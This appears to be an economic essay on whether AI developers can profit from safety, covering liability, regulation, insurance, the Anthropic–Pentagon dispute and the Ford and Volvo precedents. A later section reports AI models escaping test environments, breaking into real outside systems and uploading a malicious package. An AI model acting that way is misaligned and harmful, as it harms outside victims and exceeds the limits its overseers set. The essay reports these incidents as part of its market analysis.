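| Highest failure rate that the certifier accepts | Leader's legal costs per task | Trailing developer's legal costs per task |
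|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $40 | $10 |
| 5 per 1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 per 1,000 | $40 | $0 |

Without a safe harbour, the trailing developer has a cost advantage of $30 a task. A lenient certificate removes this advantage, and a strict one increases it to $40. A safer trailing developer should therefore lobby for a standard it can meet and the leader can't, and it may be better off with ordinary liability than with a lenient certificate.

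Private regulators may not stay strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire a government-licensed private regulator. Each regulator can pay for good inspections or save the money and inspect poorly, which in the simplest version of the model means detecting nothing. A regulator that inspects well loses 1 unit per company, while one that inspects poorly breaks even. Some companies take precautions only if they see that their regulator inspects well.

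In this model, paying the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches can fail to sustain good inspections. If good inspections persuade every company to behave safely, the regulator earns no bounties and goes back to poor inspections. Bova and his co-authors recommend that the government instead pay the regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. A regulator that inspects well and finds companies behaving safely then earns the payment minus the 1-unit cost of good inspections. One that inspects poorly misses unsafe behaviour and earns nothing, so good inspections are worthwhile if the payment is more than 1 unit.

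This calculation assumes that the government finds out about every miss. A trailing developer would therefore depend on the government having the skill to verify the checkers' work.

### Do leaders want rules that hurt their rivals?

Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Its competitors have to raise their prices, which lets the company raise its own.

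In the earlier market with losses up to $10,000 per failure, the leader earned $5.93 per task, averaged over the whole market, and the safer trailing developer earned $9.26. Suppose a new rule requires staff to review some of each model's work. The review costs the leader $1 a task, but it costs the trailing developer $4 because its tools are less efficient. Once both have adjusted their prices, the leader's earnings rise to $6.85 and the trailing developer's fall to $8.18.

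Critics suspect the leading laboratories of similar motives. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing of new models before release. Experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

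The American laws don't fit the theory well, because they put most of the costs on the leaders and exempt the small developers that a leader might want to weaken. The leaders also compete mainly with each other, and a rule that costs OpenAI and Anthropic the same amount gives neither an advantage over the other. A federal testing requirement that did not exempt small developers would fit the theory better.

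A trailing developer can use the same tactic if it has already paid for its assurance. If the review rule costs the leader $3 a task but costs the trailing developer nothing extra because its staff already do the reviews, the trailing developer's earnings rise to $10.40 and the leader's fall to $5.07. So a careful developer has a commercial reason to support strict rules, but only if they require what it already does.

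### What happened when Washington withdrew Anthropic's best models?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees who lived in the United States. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

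Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. The added safeguards apparently helped Anthropic, but only by letting it resume selling what it had been selling three weeks earlier.

This kind of intervention is hard for any developer to prepare for. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Just Security argues that the president could not have made it compulsory without a new law or some existing legal power. The Commerce Department found such a power in export controls. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing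 System* both describe the result as licensing in practice, though the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics. According to the second paper, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so a trailing developer can't gather evidence that it meets the standard.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order had less to do with safety than with the administration's long feud with Anthropic. That may be part of the explanation, but OpenAI also agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted customers at first, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration was evidently worried about very capable models in general.

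A trailing developer can benefit from this worry without doing any safety work, because a weaker model is less likely to alarm the government. RANE thought the restrictions might help Chinese developers in particular. But rivals probably didn't gain much. The order left Anthropic's other models on sale, and three weeks is less time than a bank or hospital usually needs to approve a new supplier. OpenAI won back business customers that summer, but Anthropic's unpopular new models and data-retention rule could also explain that.

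In the longer run, the episode may have helped suppliers such as Mistral, because foreign customers saw that Washington could cut off their access to American models overnight.

### Why did the Pentagon drop Anthropic?

Anthropic had already lost its largest government customer by then. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), one of two court decisions on the dispute, gives the details.

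At first, the American military rewarded Anthropic for passing its checks. Anthropic received a clearance for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Like companies' security vetting, this was pass-or-fail, but the reward for passing was much larger.

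That autumn the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI made possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

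Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and within days Hegseth formally declared the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Two courts, each applying a different law, then reached different conclusions.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
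|---|---|---|
| Result | Set aside the label under one procurement law | Upheld the exclusion under a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It has no back door into the military's systems | It can still shape Claude's behaviour through training each new version |

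The second decision is more worrying for a developer that sells safety, because an American court treated a developer's safeguards as a possible danger to the customer. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference under the 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

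The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, but not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request. Thayer (2026) gives the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a company may refuse the military's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

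Thayer has a point about what customers want, since an army that depends on a model has good reason to fear that the model will refuse an order during an operation. The two restrictions would mostly have protected people outside the department, such as Americans under surveillance, so the department was being asked to accept a risk to itself for their benefit.

### Who gained from the dispute?

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the department agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in an internal memo. The business went from one capability leader to another, and no trailing developer seems to have gained much.

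The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, or about 0.7% of its run-rate revenue that February. Anthropic feared much larger losses elsewhere and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers asked what the label meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The district court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, which limited the damage, and Anthropic's sales kept growing quickly.

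A trailing developer such as Cohere would have found it much harder to refuse, because the same $100 million would have been about two fifths of its yearly revenue.

Consumers rewarded Anthropic, at least for a while. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from the data company Sensor Tower. Almost four times as many Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones on 28 February as on the day before. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart that day, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of more than a million sign-ups a day that week.

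The Claude app was already becoming more popular before the dispute gave it a strong push. It ranked 124th on 28 January and, according to Fortune (2026), 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT. Judging by Lee's figures, it was a little over 20 places from the top by 22 February.

Even a large percentage gain left Claude far behind, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as big. ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Sunil (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* that in the same month its share of the assistant market fell below half for the first time. But Google's Gemini also gained users, without having taken a stand against the Pentagon.

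ChatGPT later returned to the top of the iPhone chart. Meta's new agent app, Muse, displaced it in September (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). Meta has a much worse safety rating than Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal was more convincing than most safety claims because the public could easily see that it had given up a government contract. The refusal proved that Anthropic would turn down some business on principle, but it wasn't evidence of how often Claude gives a patient the wrong dose. A trailing developer also can't count on the same publicity, which Anthropic got because the president attacked the company by name.

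### When do insurance premiums reward safety?

Insurers have a more practical interest in safety because they pay when something goes wrong. A hospital that runs 500,000 tasks a year and loses $10,000 per serious failure would expect to lose $5 million a year with the trailing developer's model from the break-even example and $20 million with the leader's. An insurer that adds 20% for its own costs should charge $6 million and $24 million respectively. The hospital would then see the difference in safety as a difference in price, without having to understand the tests behind it.

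If the insurer can't tell the models apart and half its customers use each, it has to charge everyone $15 million. Customers of the safer model then overpay by $9 million. They may decide not to buy insurance, which leaves the insurer with the riskier customers, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

Insurers can compare models' failure rates faster than a single buyer can, because they see claims from many customers. Telling apart failure rates of 4 and 1 per million takes 4.36 million checked tasks per model, which one hospital would need almost nine years to collect. An insurer with 50 such hospitals using each model would need about nine weeks, provided the hospitals notice the failures and report them.

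Insurance can also make people careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's countermeasures outweigh this effect. An insurer can leave the customer with part of each loss, inspect the customer's work, refuse to cover bad risks, or base each premium on the customer's own risk. But insurers that compete for market share sometimes charge too little for risk, and some encourage customers to satisfy checklists instead of preventing accidents.

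Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, partly because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a trailing developer is worth $200 million and has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the developer expects to lose only $2 million. It would not spend $10 million a year to halve the risk, because halving it would save the developer only $1 million a year.

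If the law made the small developer buy full insurance at a fair price, the same precaution would cut its premium by $25 million, enough to cover the precaution's cost. A leader worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have reason to take the precaution even without that law. Compulsory insurance therefore changes a small developer's behaviour more than a leader's. It could also ruin the small developer, whose premium without the precaution would be a quarter of the company's value.

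Trout doubts that the market will provide such insurance on its own. He recommends legally requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. This would help a trailing developer only if the law covered that developer and the insurer could measure its lower risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance but did not fund the research.

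The insurance businesses could buy in 2026 was much more modest, and many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. These exclusions usually apply whichever model the customer uses, so a safer developer gains no advantage from its record.

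Other insurers do examine the model. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. AIUC has its own standard for AI agents and combines audits with insurance. A trailing developer could have one of these companies test its prescription checker, then sell it to hospitals with insurance included. The hospital would get compensation from a well-funded insurer. This solves the main problem with a small developer's own promise to pay, which is that the developer may not have the money.

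A leader can buy the same insurance, and so can a hospital that adds its own checks to the leader's model. The trailing developer gains an advantage only if its premium is lower. Insurers rarely publish what they charge for different models, so it's hard to know whether any trailing developer pays less.

### What decides a partner's choice of model?

Apple made the most prominent choice of AI supplier so far. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that the models behind a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would be based on Google's Gemini. They said Apple had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its purposes.

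Price probably mattered too. Bloomberg had reported that Apple also held talks with Anthropic, which wanted several billion dollars a year, while Google's price was about $1 billion. Anthropic had better grades than Google in the Future of Life Institute's index both before and after the deal, so a better safety rating evidently wasn't worth the price difference to Apple.

Apple cares a great deal about one kind of safety, the privacy of its users, but it provides this itself by running the models on its own devices and servers. This is discouraging for a trailing developer with good privacy protection, because a large partner can often add that protection to a more capable model.

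Microsoft's decision to use Claude is a little more encouraging. In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's in its office assistant, Copilot, even though it owned a large stake in OpenAI and Claude ran on the servers of Microsoft's competitor Amazon. The Information reported that Microsoft had found Claude better at some Excel and PowerPoint tasks. So a partner may choose a different supplier for a narrow job despite strong commercial ties to another, but the deciding factor was again how well the model did the work.

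A partner that pays for failures might choose differently. Suppose a company sells prescription software to 100 hospitals, each with 500,000 tasks a year, and its contracts make it liable for serious errors. The comparison that would cost one hospital $109,000, or 22 cents per task in the first year, would cost this company about a fifth of a cent per task. The company could afford to repeat the test for every new version of each model, and it could lose much more by choosing the wrong model.

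## How long would a lead in safety last?

A software company that compares models whenever a new version comes out will also notice when a capability leader has caught up on safety. It then has no reason to accept a weaker model. A trailing developer therefore needs its safety lead to last long enough to earn back what the safety work cost.

If the leader in the break-even example cuts its serious failures from 4 to 2 per 1,000 tasks and the trailing developer stays at 1, the safer model is the better choice at equal prices only for buyers to whom a failure costs more than $10,000. Before the improvement, that threshold was $3,333. In the market where losses run up to $10,000, no buyer is above the new threshold, so the trailing developer has to charge half the leader's price to keep a third of the market.

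The table shows what both developers earn in that market, averaged over all tasks, once each has adjusted its price.

| Leader's serious failures per 1,000 tasks | Leader's earnings per task | Trailing developer's earnings per task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5.93 | $9.26 |
| 3 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $4.44 | $1.11 |
| 1.5 | $5.00 | $0 |
| 1 | almost $10.00 | $0 |

Small safety improvements cost the leader money, because they make the two products more alike and so intensify price competition. The leader gains only if it cuts its failures below about 1.4 per 1,000. A leader that could at most halve its failures would have a commercial reason not to reduce them at all, at least while it faced only one safer rival and no pressure from regulators or courts.

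Suppose buyers in this market run a million tasks a month, and the trailing developer has spent $50 million making its model safer and proving it. If it keeps its full safety lead, it recovers the money in about five and a half months. If the capability leader halves its own failures after three months, the trailing developer needs another 20 months to recover the rest.

### What can a leader copy?

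Published methods are the easiest thing to copy, and some developers want rivals to copy them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had published safety research so that others could benefit from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that practices also spread through hiring. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

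Amodei thinks this is less powerful for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much the practice matters.

Certificates are also easy to copy, since any developer can hire the same auditor. A long incident record is harder to copy, because a record of five years without a serious dosing error takes five years to build, whatever the budget. However, a capability leader with many more customers collects more evidence each year, and much of an old record concerns models the developer has since replaced.

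A promise is hard to copy if keeping it would cost the leader more than it costs the smaller developer. For instance, a small supplier of prescription software could promise not to change its model until each hospital's pharmacists had tested the new version. The same promise would be very expensive for a leader that releases new models every few months to customers in every industry.

A product built for one use can also keep its customers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, argues that customers usually buy a complete service, not just a model. Private data, switching costs and trust built up through contracts can protect a supplier even when a comparable model is free to download. These advantages mostly belong to the large American companies, but a trailing developer whose product is already part of a pharmacy's daily work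 has them too.

Other trailing developers may be as much of a threat as the leaders. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17% within days. Contracts tracking the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5% and 2%, though Taboga warns that other news also moved prices that week. The American leaders responded with rapid releases. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, and a safer developer that suddenly became popular could have the same problem.

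### Did Ford's safety campaign fail?

Car makers have been copying each other's safety features for much longer. In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 cars with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of a crash. It offered seat belts and dashboard padding as options. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety, while GM advertised the power and styling of its Chevrolets.

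By March 1956 Ford was running new advertisements about style and performance instead of safety. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the original advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, a poor year for the whole industry. GM's share stayed at 50.8%. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds that Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet. Ford's share rose further in 1957, to 30.4%, when the company was selling style and performance again. The campaign probably did Ford no harm, but we can't tell from the market shares whether it helped.

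Orders for the optional features are better evidence of demand. About one Ford buyer in seven ordered seat belts, and 45% ordered the padding. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month, and it couldn't keep its dealers stocked.

In Ford's survey, 14% of buyers gave safety as their main reason for choosing the car. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars. Fourteen per cent of the Ford division's 1.47 million customers is about 206,000, so the officials may have assumed, surely too generously, that every one of these buyers would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

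GM had said it would not offer belts, but changed its mind within about three months of Ford's launch. Early in 1956, however, the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands and judged 26 unacceptable, including belts sold as options on GM's Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buyers couldn't judge a belt by looking at it, and there was no agreed standard for car belts while Ford was planning its campaign. The manufacturers' association, which GM dominated, had helped block one. GM could therefore match Ford's claim even if its belts were less safe.

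### How did Volvo keep its reputation?

Volvo's best-known safety feature is the three-point seat belt, which crosses the lap and chest. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt, and Volvo began fitting it in 1959. The company let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the belt became standard around the world. Volvo still has a reputation for safety more than 60 years later.

Volvo had more to offer than the belt. Since 1970 a Volvo team has investigated real crashes involving the company's cars in Sweden, and its engineers use the findings in new designs. Rivals could copy each feature, but they couldn't quickly build the same record of crashes. Volvo also advertised safety for decades, whereas Ford gave up after a few months.

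Volvo's reputation for safety has probably outlasted much of its actual lead. In 2015 IIHS, the insurers' research body, listed nine models in which no driver had died over several years. One was a Volvo, and the others included cars from Honda, Kia, Subaru and Toyota. Safety has not made Volvo a large carmaker either. It sold about 760,000 cars in 2024, while Toyota sold more than 10 million. Ford bought Volvo's car business in 1999 and sold it in 2010 for less than a third of what it had paid.

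One false demonstration can damage even a safety reputation like Volvo's. In 1990 Volvo ran an advertisement in which a monster truck drove over a row of cars and crushed all but the Volvo. The people who staged the event had reinforced the Volvo and weakened some of the other cars. Volvo withdrew the advertisement after the Texas attorney general investigated.

Public crash tests made it easier for buyers to compare cars, but they also helped rivals catch up. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, introduced ratings of one to five stars in the 1990s. By the mid-2000s most cars it tested earned four or five stars, so buyers could learn little from the ratings. NHTSA made the tests harder from the 2011 model year.

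A new test can reveal a lead that older tests did not. In 2012 IIHS began testing crashes in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, only a Volvo and an Acura got the top rating. By 2017 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models to do better on the test, and IIHS gave nearly three quarters of them the top rating.

A common test lets buyers see that a company is safer, but rivals also learn from it exactly what they have to improve. If there is no such test, as in 1956, rivals can simply copy the safer company's claims. Volvo had several years to benefit from its lead on the IIHS test because redesigning a car is slow. AI developers can retrain a model in months, so a trailing developer with a lead in safety would probably have much less time to benefit from it.

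### Did break-ins during tests drive customers away?

A trailing developer could also gain if the leaders' safety failed, as it did in the summer of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told the test was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

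*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. OpenAI's models had also escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

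Customers didn't leave in any visible numbers. *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026) reports figures from the payment-card company Ramp, which show Anthropic with 41% of American businesses as customers in May and OpenAI with 39%. By October the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%. Kharazian found that businesses' total spending on AI rose by 1.65% that month to a new peak. Begeek lists performance, price and restrictions on data as the reasons companies switch between models. Consumers seem to have been just as forgiving, since Meta's Muse became the most popular iPhone app in September, the month after the news about Meta's model.

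These figures can't rule out a small effect. Anthropic might have grown faster without the incidents, and a bank that decided in September to change supplier might not switch until its contract ended. But customers had little reason to leave. The victims were outsiders, and the break-ins happened in the developers' own tests, not in customers' work. Customers who wanted to leave Anthropic for another leader would also have found similar problems at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

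A trailing developer with no such incidents would still have had to show that its models were better behaved, because the models might have been too weak to break into anything, or the developer might not have looked for incidents.

### Who gains from a rival's accident?

Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly in other industries. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that a serious crash cost an American airline about 1% of its market value on average, and found little evidence that passengers stayed away.

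*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) looked at how a crash affected the share prices of other airlines. Shares tended to rise for airlines that had many routes in common with the airline involved, which suggests that some passengers switched to them. Shares tended to fall for airlines with little overlap, which suggests that some people flew less. By the same logic, an accident at an AI leader would help a trailing developer most if the leader's customers had already approved that developer as a second supplier.

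Sometimes a scandal at one company damages trust in its rivals so much that they lose more sales than they gain from customers switching to them. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Volkswagen's 2015 emissions-cheating scandal reduced other German car makers' sales in the United States by roughly 100,000 cars, even though some buyers switched to them from Volkswagen. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found that after a wave of toy recalls in 2007, makers of infant and preschool toys lost sales even if they had recalled nothing.

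Suppose three AI leaders have 300 customers each and a trailing developer has 100. After an accident at one leader, 5% of its customers, or 15, switch to other suppliers in proportion to those suppliers' size. The trailing developer gains about two of them. If the accident also leads 2% of the trailing developer's own customers to stop using AI, it loses two and is no better off. To gain customers overall, it needs to attract more than its proportional share of those who switch, so it has to show before the accident that its product is different. California's regulators distinguished between companies in this way when they suspended Cruise's driverless permits but not Waymo's.

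According to Ralph Nader, whose account Ronan cites, GM's managers complained to Ford that talking about crashes in its campaign would put people off driving in general. A trailing developer that advertises by warning customers about AI failures similarly risks putting them off AI in general.

### What happens if the leaders slow down?

In November 2026 two leaders announced or proposed limits on themselves. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions) first. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026)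 reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from capability work to projects such as alignment.

The effect on a trailing developer depends on which gap shrinks more. The table shows four possibilities for the break-even example, in which the leader completes 90% of tasks and the trailing developer completes 80%.

| Change at the leader | Loss per failure above which the safer model wins at equal prices |
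|---|---|
| None | $3,333 |
| Its lead in completed tasks halves | $1,667 |
| Its serious failures halve | $10,000 |
| Both | $5,000 |

If both halve, the trailing developer is worse off, because its advantage in safety shrinks by two thirds, from three failures per 1,000 tasks to one, while the leader's advantage in capability shrinks by half.

Anthropic's training delay will probably do little to narrow the capability gap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, but thinks this figure is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days with every new model would matter more, since the delays add up. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office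 work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

Anthropic was also improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Investors didn't seem to think the training delay would hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

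The pause on general releases could help a trailing developer more, because customers can only buy models that have been released. In early December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leaders' released models. If every leader stopped releasing models for six weeks and the open-weight developer kept its pace, the lag would fall to 51 days. But Anthropic's pause doesn't apply to OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic can release a much better model when the pause ends. A trailing developer that trains on answers from the leaders' models would also have fewer new answers to learn from.

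Anthropic's evidence of safety is improving. The company has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which few trailing developers could match. But much of its new work is meant to prevent theft, misuse and loss of control, and won't necessarily reduce private harms such as wrong doses in a hospital. A trailing developer that sells protection from such harms has less to fear from Anthropic's progress than one that presents itself as generally more responsible.

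One-off pauses are also hard for outsiders to assess. After Anthropic made temporary changes of pace in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI says its own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

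OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models score lower. Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. In its proposal, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

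If governments or developers did agree on a binding limit on capability, a trailing developer could keep improving while the leaders waited. Once it reached the limit, customers would have less reason to choose a leader for its capability, and safety and price would matter more. But any leader that wanted to go further would have to prove its safeguards first, and it could then show the same proof to the trailing developer's customers.
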